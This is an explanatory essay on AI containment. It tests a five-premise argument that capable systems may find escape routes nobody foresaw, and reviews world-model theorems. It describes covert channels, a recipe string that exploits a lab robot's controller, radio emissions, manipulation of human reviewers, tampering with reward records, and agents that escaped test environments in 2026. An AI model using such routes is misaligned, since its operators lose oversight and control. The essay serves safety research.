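# World models and AI containment: why a capable system might find ways out that people did not foresee

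## The argument and the terms it uses

AI containment is the practice of limiting an AI system's effects on the world to channels that its operators have chosen. Engineers usually run the system on an isolated computer, restrict what it can send out, and have people check what it sends. Writers on AI have debated the idea since at least the early 1990s, mostly under the name "boxing", and computer security researchers faced a version of the same problem twenty years earlier. A recurring doubt is that operators can block only the ways out that they have thought of, and a capable system may find others. Whether this doubt is sound depends on several separate claims, which are easier to distinguish with an example.

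Suppose a drug company wants a molecule that blocks a certain protein without poisoning the patient. It installs an AI system on a computer in a locked room, with no network connection. The system receives the protein's structure and a few million records of earlier experiments. Once a week it produces a ranked list of ten candidate molecules, each with a recipe. Two chemists read the list, and the recipes they approve go by memory stick to a robot that makes the molecules. The test results come back the same way.

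The *container* is the software, hardware and rules that should enforce containment. Here it consists of the locked room, the missing network card, the software that limits the output to ten entries and the rule about the two chemists. The *output channel* is the path by which the system's outputs are supposed to reach the world, in this case the weekly list. Containment still allows the system to affect the world, and the company is paying for those effects. People will order reagents, run reactions and perhaps one day dose patients because of what was on the list. Without an output channel, the system would be very well contained, but the company would get no drugs from it.

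A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its next action, given what it has observed and the goal its operators gave it. For the drug system, the action is a list, the observations are the data and test results, and the goal is a molecule that works. A *world model* is information inside a system that predicts what follows from an action in a given state. If something in the drug system predicts that an extra fluorine atom at one position will make a molecule bind more tightly, that is part of a world model. A world model does not have to be written by hand or look like a map or a simulation.

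Suppose a candidate molecule glows under the lamp of the lab's measuring instrument, so it registers as a strong binder even though it binds nothing. If the container's designers never considered glowing molecules, this is an *unanticipated output*, but the molecule stays in its test tube and the container has held. Now suppose the robot's controller is connected to the company network, and a flaw in its file reader makes it run a certain odd string of characters in a recipe as a command. A list containing that string affects the network, which the designers believed they had cut off. This is an *escape route*, a sequence of outputs whose effects pass the container's limits against the operators' intent. The program does not have to copy itself anywhere for this to count.

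### Five premises and a conclusion

The argument for worrying about such cases runs as follows.

1. **Modelling.** A useful system models what it works on.
2. **Reach.** In a capable system, that model reaches the container, its operators or the system itself.
3. **Search.** Better search over the model finds outputs that people did not anticipate.
4. **Open routes.** Some of those outputs pass the container's limits.
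5. **Selection.** Something in the system's goals or training selects them.

The conclusion is that a list of blocked routes does not assure containment.

*Search* in premise 3 means any process that generates candidate outputs and keeps those that score well, whether the scores come from trying the outputs in the world or from predicting their results. The drug system might score a billion molecules by prediction and show the chemists ten.

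The conclusion is compatible with a container that holds for decades. It is only that the operators cannot be sure the container will hold because they have blocked every route on a list, however long, of those they thought of. A proof that no other route exists would be a different kind of support. The premises do not require malice, consciousness or a longing for freedom, although premise 5 does require something that drives the system's behavior as such a longing would drive a person's.

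The drug system is a *narrow system* if its training covered only this task and its data. A general language model doing the same job would have been trained on much more than chemistry, which makes premise 2 much easier to satisfy. The drug system is closer to a *tool AI*, which computes and displays options and leaves people to act on them. It is not an *agent*, a system that itself takes actions over several steps to reach a goal. Researchers dispute whether the argument applies to tool AIs at all.

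### Where the argument comes from

Premise 4 is the oldest part of the argument. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing the data to the program's owner. He listed possible leaks, including obvious ones such as writing the data to a file in the owner's directory. A much less obvious leak is the bill for the service. The owner must see it, so the program can encode a few bits of the data in the amount.

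A program can pass data to an accomplice program even through file locks. On a system that refuses to open a file already in use, the program opens a file to signal a one and closes it to signal a zero. The accomplice tries to open the same file and reads the bit from whether the attempt fails. With two more files as clocks, the pair can pass a stream of bits. The program can also vary how heavily it uses the machine while the accomplice watches for slowdowns. That channel is noisy, but suitable coding gets the message through as long as the program's load slows the accomplice at all.

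Lampson called channels like the slowdowns *covert* because nobody intended them to carry information. He said that forbidding the confined program to call any other program would certainly work, but he thought this quite impractical. The alternative was to list every channel and block each one, and he doubted that there was a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. Still, he expected the number of channels to be large but finite, argued that a trustworthy supervisor program was possible, and suggested that customers who could accept some leakage might limit how much information a covert channel could carry.

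The AI argument shares Lampson's difficulty of listing every way out, but it has no equivalent of his adversary. Lampson's program has a human owner who planned the leak and is waiting to receive it, so premise 5 follows from the setup. Nobody has planned a leak in the drug system, so the premise needs separate support there.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) discussed Eric Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines, physically or by rules, so that people could examine and use their results safely. Vinge thought this intrinsically impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. One hour for the masters would be about 114 years for the prisoner, who would surely, over time, come up with "helpful advice" that also opened the door. Vinge expected that any rules strict enough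 to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that competition would favor the rivals.

The way out in this story is the approved output channel, which is an advance on Lampson's file locks. The same essay also contains an early sketch of premises 1 and 3. Vinge wrote that natural selection has to try things out in the world, whereas people can run "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster, and that machines would run them faster still. But the house analogy takes premise 5 for granted, because a person locked in a house already wants to leave.

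Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, later examined a more restricted system, the *oracle*, whose only intended output is answers to questions. They found considerable challenges even with this restriction, and criticized various methods of controlling an oracle.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then put boxing into a larger scheme. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) condenses the scheme into a table with two classes. Motivation selection tries to give a system acceptable goals. Capability control limits what it can do, and includes four methods:

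- boxing, which restricts the system's sensors and actuators
- incentives, which make it depend on rewards that people control
- stunting, which gives it poor hardware or poor data
- tripwires, which shut it down automatically at a sign of danger

Bostrom's discussion of boxing illustrates the problem with relying on a list of blocked escape routes. In John Danaher's summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a computer sealed in a room with no network could still influence devices outside by moving electrons around in its processor to generate radio waves. Danaher asks how many readers had thought of radio before somebody pointed it out. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio, might close that route, but the operators still wouldn't know how many others they had missed.

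Boxing can also restrict information, down to a teletype that prints only "yes" or "no". Bostrom worried that a clever system could manipulate the person reading the teletype, though he granted that one-word answers would make this difficult. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, describes the underlying trade-off: the system must interact with the world to be useful, and small interactions are hard to eliminate.

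Tripwires have some advantage over boxes, because a detector can in principle catch an escape by a route nobody listed. Bostrom thought them useful during development, but he also thought an advanced system might get round one in a way its designers had not anticipated, which would be the same problem that boxes have.

### Taking out one premise at a time

The conclusion needs all five premises, and variations on the drug company show what happens when one is missing.

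Replace the system with a program that draws molecules and recipes at random. It has no world model. It could print the string that upsets the robot's controller, but only by luck, and at odds the company can estimate in advance. (A program that learned by trial and error on the real robot would be a harder case, since the world then does the work of the model, much as in Vinge's account of natural selection.)

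A good model might instead cover only chemistry. It predicts binding and toxicity but does not represent the memory stick, the controller or the two chemists. Two lists that differ only in what they do to the controller get the same predicted score, so more searching does not help to tell them apart. The company might try to produce such a model by restricting the data. Bostrom considered that idea, using the example of a system that could process only facts about peptide chemistry. According to IEET, he doubted that it would be reliable, because a dataset that looks narrow may contain implied facts about other things, or bear on other fields in ways that people do not understand. He had a superintelligent system in mind, and how far his point applies to an ordinary drug-design program is an empirical question.

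Premise 3 fails if the system may only name one of 200 molecules that the chemists have already examined, with recipes they wrote themselves. However good the model is, people have anticipated every output. The company gets a useful recommendation but no new molecules. Even so, the designers should resist adding conveniences. If the system may return ten of the 200 in order of preference, its choice and ordering can carry about 76 bits, compared with fewer than eight for a single name, and Lampson would have counted that as a channel.

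Security engineers would most like to remove premise 4. *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states this hope clearly. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), then no computer can break the right kind of cipher built on them, however clever its software. If security against malicious programs were that strong, a system's intelligence and goals would not matter. This conditional seems right, but a cipher cannot secure the drug company's output channel, because the chemists have to be able to read the list and act on it. Encrypting everything else in the building does not change what happens when they do.

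The remaining question is whether the system would select the string, assuming that the string exists and works and that the system's model is good enough to predict what it does. If the system ranks lists purely by how well the molecules should bind, the string adds nothing to a list's score, so the ranking doesn't favor that list over the enormous number of equally good ones. But if training rewards the system for the *recorded* test results and the string lets it alter those records, the string raises the score, and further training would favor outputs that contain it.

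### What makes the worry reasonable

To call escape a reasonable worry is to claim that it is more than conceivable, but not that it will happen. For the worry to be reasonable, each of the five premises should be supported by a theorem, an experiment or an incident, and there should be no good reason to think that they cannot all be true of one system. AI agents escaped their test environments in 2026. This shows that the combination is possible for some systems, but not how common it is.

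The argument depends on five premises, all of which must hold. If a reader gives each one a probability of 0.9, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. At 0.5 each, it is about 3 percent. Both figures are only illustrations. A 3 percent chance is too low to predict that all five hold. But the argument concludes only that containment is not assured, and 3 percent is far too high for the operators of a dangerous system to call containment assured.

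The more harm an escape could do, the stronger the operators' evidence for the container has to be. If the worst outcome is that a competitor reads the company's list of molecules, a locked door and a sensible checklist are probably enough. If the system could do great and irreversible harm, the people who vouch for the container need better evidence than that checklist. In Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us*, Bostrom goes further and cautions against taking any chances if artificial superintelligence is even a remote possibility. This is too strict as a rule for decisions, because most courses of action carry a remote possibility of disaster, including not developing the drug. It works better as a reason to investigate the argument's premises early.

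Some critics think that the stakes are lower because people can correct their mistakes. *Superintelligence 13* quotes two of them. The science writer Brian Clegg felt that Bostrom had given too little thought to simply pulling the plug, if necessary at the power station. The technology writer Kevin Kelly regarded the matter as engineering, in which people who dislike an AI's decisions will change its algorithms. These remedies will be enough for many failures, but they depend on somebody noticing in time and on the damage being reversible. Lampson had already pointed out that customers can tell from wrong answers when a program does its job badly, but generally see no sign when it leaks.

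## Whether competence requires a world model

The drug system satisfies premise 1 by design, since it ranks molecules by predicted binding. Engineers train many other systems by rewarding actions that work, without asking them to predict anything, and call these systems *model-free*. For them, premise 1 is the substantial claim that any system that is useful enough will contain a model anyway.

*Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) takes the opposite view, that a robot can act competently without a world model. It proposes building robots out of many simple processes that run in parallel, each connected directly to the world through sensors and motors. One process might steer the robot away from anything close while another heads for open space. No central part keeps a picture of the room, and the processes pass little information to each other. Several mobile robots built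 this way worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. The slogan for this view is that the world is its own best model, because a robot that can look at the door again does not have to predict where the door will be.

If Brooks is right about capable systems in general, the argument about containment is much weaker. A system that predicts nothing can still look for ways out by trying actions in the world, but trials are slow and its operators can watch them.

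### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument on the other side is about twenty years older. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) presented a theorem meant to show that a regulator must model the system it regulates, which designers had treated as optional. A regulator is anything that keeps some quantity where it should be, such as a thermostat. Conant and Ashby wrote that, under very broad conditions, a regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must have the same structure as the thing it controls.

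Conant and Ashby proved less than the title of their paper states. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), they showed that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state in the same way. They then interpreted this mapping from states to responses as a model. But the mapping can give the same response to every state. If a greenhouse's vent is best left open in all weathers, for example, a regulator that always keeps it open is as successful and as simple as a regulator can be. By this standard it is a model of the weather, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it.

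The theorem is also limited by the word "simple". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that it covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. They repair the theorem by changing what it means to have a model. In their version, the regulator and its environment are two machines that update in step, and someone specifies which of their joint states are good, such as all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The regulator is good if there is a non-empty set of good joint states that the pair never leaves once inside.

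An observer can attribute beliefs to a regulator such as a thermostat. Suppose that, in normal operation, the heater is on only when the room is between 19 and 24 degrees, and off only when it is between 20 and 25. The observer can read "heater on" as the belief that the temperature is between 19 and 24. When the heater switches off, the belief changes to between 20 and 25, which is also true. Virgo and colleagues proved that a regulator is good exactly when an observer can interpret it as updating its beliefs consistently and always believing that the environment is in a good state.

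The repaired theorem covers every good regulator, including robots like those of Brooks, but only because it allows the model to be trivial. A doorstop counts as a good regulator even though it has a single state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one has a model that changes with every clue, and Virgo and colleagues expect many interesting systems to lie between the two. They also stress that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system. The theorem gives premise 1 little support, since searching through a doorstop's beliefs would not reveal a new way to do anything.

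Control theorists have a stricter result, the *internal model principle*. Ruffini (2025) explains in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that a controller that cancels a class of disturbances perfectly must contain a working copy of whatever generates them. To cancel a steady 50-hertz hum, for example, it needs an internal component that oscillates at 50 hertz. The classical result is for linear systems, and nonlinear ones need further assumptions. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) spell out the assumptions of a more abstract version. It requires that the disturbances come from an environment the controller cannot influence, and that the whole system reach its target states from any starting point and stay there permanently. It also requires another assumption that they find rather difficult to motivate. Where the principle applies,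 it guarantees only that the controller contains information about the disturbance.

Ruffini also offers an alternative that requires neither linearity nor perfect regulation. It compares how far a computer could compress the record of the world's output with the regulator on and off. Suppose the record compresses to Δ fewer bits with the regulator on. Under a prior that favors short programs, explanations in which the regulator shares much less than Δ bits of information with the world are then improbable, and each missing bit makes them about half as likely. The result does not rule out a regulator that has no information about the world and succeeds by luck.

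### Reading a model off an agent's choices

The theorem by Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind comes much closer to supporting premise 1. It applies to agents that can reach many different goals, and the model it describes is a set of actual predictions about the environment.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the full state and can reach every state from every other, though it may take many steps. A world model is an estimate P̂ of every such probability, with a known limit on the error.

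A simple goal is to be in one of a set of states, perhaps while taking a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine simple ones in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room, in either order, and then return to its charger. The *goal depth* n is the number of sub-goals the agent must reach one after another, which is three for the robot.

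The *failure rate* δ is the gap between the best achievable chance of reaching a goal and the agent's chance, divided by the best achievable chance. If the best possible policy would succeed 80 percent of the time and the agent succeeds 60 percent of the time, δ is 0.25. On a hard goal, an agent that succeeds one time in a hundred has a failure rate of zero if no policy could do better. The theorem assumes that the agent's failure rate is at most δ for every goal up to depth n. It assumes nothing about how the agent works inside, how it was trained, or whether it is rational.

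Under these conditions, the agent's policy alone determines an estimate of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.10 at depth 51 and √(0.5/200) = 0.05 at depth 201, so halving the bound takes about four times the depth. A much less reliable agent can have the same bound at greater depth. An agent with δ = 0.9, which achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate, has a bound of 0.10 if it maintains that rate up to depth 501. For very rare events, the bound is large relative to P, and an imperfect agent may have learned nothing about some of them.

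### How the either-or questions work

The proof describes a procedure for extracting the model. Suppose a laboratory robot heats a flask, and the reaction gives the right product with probability 0.7. An observer wants to find this number but can only give the robot goals and see which action it would take first.

For each goal, the robot must press one of two buttons and run the reaction ten times. It satisfies the goal if it presses the left button and gets the product *at most k* times, or if it presses the right button and gets the product *more than k* times. Both outcomes cannot happen, and the choice of button commits the robot to one of them.

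With k = 3, more than three successes are almost certain, so an optimal agent presses the right-hand button. With k = 6, the chance of more than six successes is 65 percent, so it still presses the right-hand button. With k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 62 percent, so it presses the left-hand one. The agent switches at the median number of successes, which is always within one of the average. Here the average is 10 × 0.7 = 7.

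*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives an estimator that also works for agents that choose at random. The observer records the probability that the agent picks "more than k" for each k from 0 to 10, adds up these probabilities, subtracts a half and divides by the number of attempts. The optimal robot picks "more than k" for the seven values from 0 to 6, so the estimate is (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. Richens and colleagues' formula gives the same number from the switching point.

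A worse agent makes the observer's estimate less precise, but still informative. With δ = 0.5, the robot may switch to the left button as early as k = 6 or as late as k = 8. It can switch at 6 because the left button's 35 percent chance of success is just over half of the other's 65 percent. Switching at 5 or 9 would exceed its failure rate, so the observer's estimate is 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, with one sub-goal for the button and two for each attempt (getting back to the flask and heating it, then seeing the required result). Depth 51 corresponds to 25 attempts and depth 201 to 100. For an agent with no failures, the bound equals the standard error an experimenter would get by trying the action (n − 1)/2 times and counting the successes. The agent's policy therefore contains at least about as much information about the reaction as those trials would provide,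 and the same is true for every other action in every other state.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated environment with 20 states, 5 actions, and at most five possible outcomes for each action in each state. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behavior, with ten agents for each amount, and asked them questions of increasing depth. The table gives the mean error of the recovered probabilities.

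| Steps of experience | Questions up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

All the agents broke the theorem's main assumption. At every depth they failed completely on some goals (δ = 1), which makes the bound useless for them. The procedure still worked, and its error shrank roughly as 1/√n, where n is the depth the agents could handle at a low average failure rate. This is encouraging, because no real system will keep its failure rate below a set limit on every possible goal.

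But these agents were model-based. Each had learned an explicit model from its experience and used it to choose its actions, and the procedure had access only to those choices. So the experiment tests whether an observer can recover a model that is known to be there, not whether one appears in an agent that nobody built to have it. The error that remained at great depth probably came from the agents' learned models. An agent with 10,000 random steps has tried each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times, and the frequency of a one-in-five event over 100 trials is typically off by about 0.03.

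### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound becomes useless at n = 1, and a second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that this is a fact about such agents rather than a weakness of the proof. The theorem covers *myopic* agents, which care only about the state that immediately follows their next action. An observer cannot learn anything about the size of any transition probability from a myopic agent, even a perfect one.

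A perfect myopic agent needs only a table with the best action for every current state and every set of target states. In an environment where all actions have the same effects, every action is equally good, so every such table is perfect, whatever the probabilities of those effects are. An observer who has only the table cannot rule this environment out. Knowing that the actions differ helps little, since they might differ only slightly. The table then shows which action is best for each set of target states, but not how good it is.

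A system that pursues only immediate goals can achieve them perfectly while containing only a ranking of its options, so premise 1 does not hold for every competent system.

It is less clear whether practical myopic systems will lack a model. The environment with 20 states has about a million possible sets of target states, so the full table has some 20 million entries. The transition probabilities are only 2,000 numbers, and an agent that stores them can work out any entry in the table. A system with limited memory, trained on a wide range of immediate goals, might well end up storing something like those 2,000 numbers. This argument rests only on the memory saved, and the theorem shows that no stronger argument is available.

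### Random choices, hidden states and average performance

The first theorem assumes an agent that never acts at random and that sees the whole state of its environment. Real systems often act at random and can rarely see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If agents can act at random, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that presses a random button on every either-or goal achieves at least half of the best possible chance of success, but its presses contain no information. Below one half, the proof works with a larger error bound. For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and depth 201, the bound is about 0.07 instead of 0.05.

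Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough, at least for agents that do not act at random. "At most seven successes in ten" is really a list of 968 alternatives, one for each order in which the successes and failures could come. The observer can ask the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures instead. If the laboratory robot prefers three successes in a row to a single failure, but a single failure to four successes in a row, then p³ ≥ 1 − p ≥ p⁴. These two answers already place p between about 0.68 and 0.72. (The experiment with 20 states used questions of this sort.)

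The result on hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent and the agent never knows where it is. Cifuentes explains that an agent wandering at random will eventually reach every state it has to visit, and the goals have no deadline. The agent only has to think about its first decision, which button to press, and for that it has to know the odds. A penalty for slowness might make the result false. The result also depends on the goals being about the real states. If the goals are only about what the agent observes, and everything looks the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the environment.

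One objection to the whole approach is that the goals in the proof amount to prediction questions, so an agent that answers them all correctly will unsurprisingly have the answers. A real system might be excellent at the goals that people care about and very bad at pressing buttons to bet on its own success. The objection seems partly right, but part of the reply is that useful agents ordinarily have to weigh one plan against another. A maintenance robot that can either attempt a repair or fetch an engineer has to act on which is more likely to work, and the odds can be worked out from enough such choices. How many of these choices a given system faces, and about which parts of its world, depends on the system and can't be derived from the theorem.

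Nayebi requires the agent to do well on average rather than on every goal, which is easier to defend for real systems. The proof treats each goal as a bet and measures how much a wrong bet lowers the chance of winning. At k = 6, the laboratory robot's two buttons have winning chances of 65 and 35 percent. If the robot presses the wrong one a tenth of the time, it loses about 5 percent of its achievable chance. A loss well below 5 percent therefore means that the robot nearly always picks the right button. When the two chances are almost equal, a wrong press makes little difference, so good performance is almost no evidence that the robot knows which button is better.

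The weaker assumption gives a weaker guarantee. In the bound of Richens and colleagues, for any failure rate below 1, an observer can make the error as small as desired by going to greater depth. In Nayebi's bound, part of the allowed error depends only on the average failure rate and does not shrink with depth. This makes sense because an average allows the agent to be badly wrong about a few transitions if it is right about the rest.

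For environments that the agent sees only in part, Nayebi has the agent bet on what it will observe after a given sequence of actions, instead of giving it goals about states it can't see. To keep its average failure low, the agent must pick the right side of most bets that are not close to even. It also needs memory. Suppose a robot stands in front of a closed door after seeing somebody either lock or unlock it. The door looks the same in both cases, but the right bets about what happens when the robot pushes it are opposite, so a robot that doesn't remember what it saw must lose in one of them.

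Bets for or against an event do not reveal its exact probability to an observer, even if the agent bets perfectly. Each bet shows only whether the agent thinks the probability is above or below one half, and Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities in which all the best bets are the same. To find the exact probability, the observer has to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, then vary that chance to see when the agent switches to the lottery.

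In most of these results, the agent is told its task, and the observer extracts the agent's world model by changing the task. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers an agent that can rely only on its own past, so any information it has about the world must be in its memory.

### From having a model to using one

The theorems show that the policy contains the information. Richens and colleagues themselves say this does not establish that the agent uses it to plan. In principle, the policy could be a huge table that pairs every history and goal with an action. An observer could extract the transition probabilities from the table with either-or questions, even though the table never computes a prediction. Premise 3 also requires the agent to search over the model.

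Real systems are far too small to be tables of that kind, so they have to compress what they have learned. A compact predictor that serves many goals is a natural way to do this. Richens and colleagues cite evidence of implicit world models, and possibly of planning, in networks that nobody designed to have them. Experiments on language models are needed to determine how much world modeling and planning those models do.

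The theorem implies that if a robot made of simple reflexes could reach any goal of depth 51, its policy would contain a fairly accurate model of its surroundings, even if no engineer had put one there and no single part of the robot held it. Brooks may still be right that designers don't need to build in a model. His office robots are not a counterexample to the theorem, because avoiding obstacles and wandering around falls far short of reaching every goal of that depth.

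Richens and colleagues suggest that the people who run a container could extract the world model from an agent they do not understand and use it to check the agent's plans. At present this is realistic only for toy environments. An environment with twenty states and five actions already has 2,000 probabilities, each of which takes several questions to estimate, and a machine with a hundred on-off switches has about 10³⁰ states. The extracted model could also mislead operators. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if the agent is less competent than the observer assumes, the model may fit the agent's behavior and still be wrong about the world.

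An agent can also know what follows from its actions without knowing how its environment works. If a warning lamp and a lock always change at the same moment, an agent can predict both perfectly, and reach every goal that involves them, without knowing which controls the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same one. If the operators rewire the lock, the agent's old model may no longer be accurate. Nayebi adds that even a perfect record of what each action leads to is not generally enough to determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion.

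The assumption that fits containment least well is that the agent can get from every state to every other. The proof relies on it because the robot has to return to the flask for each new attempt. A working container violates this assumption, since no sequence of actions leads from the inside to the outside. The best achievable chance of reaching any goal outside is then zero. Every policy does equally well at those goals, so good performance is no evidence about what the agent has learned of the outside.

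The argument does not apply much better to a container with a flaw. If the flaw lets the agent out but not back in, the agent can use it only once, so there are no ten attempts to bet on. The same is true of an explosion in the laboratory or any other step the agent cannot undo. An agent may still have information about such steps, from its training data or by analogy with things it has tried, but its competence at everything else does not guarantee that it does.

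## How much of the world a narrow system must model

According to Premise 2, a capable system's world model includes the container, its operators or the system itself. The theorem by Richens and colleagues does not establish this for a narrow system, because it assumes an agent that can pursue goals about every part of its environment. A chess engine's only goal is to win at chess. What a narrow system has to model depends on which parts of the world affect its success at its task, and these often don't include the container.

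### Agents that are good at some things

*World Models in Pieces* contains a proof that an imperfect agent of a certain kind cannot keep its failure rate below a fixed limit on goals of every depth. The agent never acts at random, and it chooses each action from its goal and the current state alone, without memory. Suppose it has a failure rate of 10 percent on some goal. Someone can then ask it to reach that goal 44 times in a row, returning to the start each time. Its chance of finishing the series is at most 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1 percent, of the best achievable chance, and longer series are worse still. (The proof takes for granted that the agent handles each repetition as it would handle the goal on its own, which is plausible but not certain.)

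An imperfect agent of this kind therefore meets the main condition of the theorem by Richens and colleagues only up to some depth, which limits the accuracy the theorem can guarantee.

*World Models in Pieces* tests one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable chance of success depends only on that transition. The observer asks whether the agent would rather bet on exactly *r* successes in a series of attempts or on exactly *r* + 1. If the agent does well on these goals, the observer can estimate the transition's probability from its choices. For an event with P = 0.5 and 100 attempts, the error is at most 0.005 if the agent's failure rate is zero, and this bound rises to about 0.04 if the failure rate is 10 percent. To certify the transition, the observer must already have a good estimate of its true probability, so operators can learn what the agent knows about a step they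 already understand, but nothing new about the step itself.

The same work illustrates the idea with an agent in a maze of 625 squares. The agent learned a model of the maze from random walks and used it to plan routes. The experimenters put a key and a door at steps that had passed the test, and a pen and some paper at steps that had failed. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by nearly the best route, but on the way to the pen and paper it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The outcome is unsurprising, since the experimenters already knew where the model was good, but it shows how uneven one agent's knowledge of one environment can be.

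By this standard, the drug system's good record with molecules is evidence that it models binding and toxicity, but it isn't evidence either way about whether the system models the lock on the door. Nayebi points out more generally that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

A system may still represent more than its task requires. Nayebi proves that an agent's memory contains exactly the tested distinctions if the agent performs nearly perfectly and its memory has no spare capacity. The second condition is an assumption that ordinary training does not enforce, though efficiency gives engineers some reason to aim for it. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues proved that agents which achieve aims given in language must have partial world models, covering the states and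 actions that matter for those aims. In their tabletop robot experiments, agents using partial models had fewer options to search and earned higher rewards than agents using full ones.

### Rare events

Even for an agent that can reach every goal, the theorem by Richens and colleagues guarantees little about how accurately it models rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.01, an agent with no failures and a goal depth of 51, the permitted error is √(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 50), or about 0.02, which is twice the probability itself. An agent that treats the event as impossible is wrong by only 0.01, well within the bound. Reducing the bound to the size of the probability takes a depth of 199, or about two million for a one-in-a-million event.

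An experimenter would have the same difficulty. If an event has a 1 percent chance of happening in each trial, there is a 78 percent chance that it never happens in the 25 trials that correspond to depth 51.

An escape route that stays open is probably one that ordinary use hardly ever triggers. If one output in a hundred got past the container, the operators would probably notice and fix the problem.

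This can happen because the route depends on luck. It might work only if both chemists are ill and a temporary replacement approves the list without reading it. Then P is small and the bound is loose. But a route can also work every time, after an output that nobody would normally produce. For example, once the odd string in the drug company's recipe arrives, the controller runs it with a probability close to 1, where the bound is tight. An agent that could reach any goal involving the controller would have to know about the string. The drug system has no goals about the controller, so the theorem does not cover it.

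### What one goal reveals

To compare one goal with many, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an observer learns about an environment from a policy that is optimal for a single reward. With *n* states and *m* actions, the observer learns *n* log₂ *m* bits, which is about 46 bits for 20 states and 5 actions. A full model of the same environment consists of 1,900 independent probabilities, which would take thousands of bits to write down to two decimal places.

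A policy without memory or randomness is a table that gives one action for each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 5²⁰ possible tables, or about 95 trillion. The observer initially treats all environments as equally likely. Almost every environment has exactly one optimal table, and each table is optimal in an equal share of environments, because swapping the labels of two actions in some state turns an environment where one table is optimal into one where another is. Learning which table is optimal therefore narrows the possibilities to one 95-trillionth of what they were, which amounts to 46 bits of information. The result is the same for every reward that differs between at least two states, and it hardly depends on how far ahead the agent looks.

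So a system can be perfect at one task while its behavior reveals only a tiny fraction of what a full model contains, which makes high performance at a single task poor evidence for a broad model. But the 46 bits measure only what the finished policy reveals. The system that produced the policy may contain much more, because it could have used a complete simulator of the environment to work out the table. The result also requires a perfect policy and a fully visible environment. Harwood and colleagues leave imperfect policies, memory and hidden states to later work.

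### An agent that treats the outside world as frozen

Someone who wants a general system might try to limit its model on purpose. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) designed such an agent in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. It runs on a computer in a sealed room, where it exchanges text with a human operator who gives it rewards. It works in episodes and tries to maximize only the reward for the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn nothing, so nothing the operator then does outside can raise that episode's reward.

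This arrangement is enough only if the agent's model matches it. The rewards are stored in the computer's memory, where somebody could alter them later. The agent might model its reward as the number the operator typed or as the number the memory finally holds. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the agent's experience equally well. An agent with the second model might trick the operator into starting a process outside that changes the stored number.

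Cohen and colleagues try to exclude such models by penalizing the memory they use during an episode. Each candidate model is a program with unlimited memory between episodes, when it can work out what has happened outside, and a fixed amount during an episode. Each bit of that fixed amount multiplies the model's initial probability by a factor β, which is less than one. With β = 0.001, ten extra bits make a model initially 10³⁰ times less probable. A model needs extra memory to follow outside events during an episode, and it can save that memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

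Cohen and colleagues expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that the outside world exists even if it never observes it. The only difference should be that the agent stops predicting it can gain reward by changing that world, so premise 2 may still hold while the agent has no use for what it knows about the outside.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches one. The proof makes three demanding assumptions. The true environment must be among the candidates, so the agent has to consider programs that simulate the whole world, and no real computer could run such an agent. The room must stop all information from leaving. And every harmful model that predicts accurately enough must need more memory than a perfectly accurate one.

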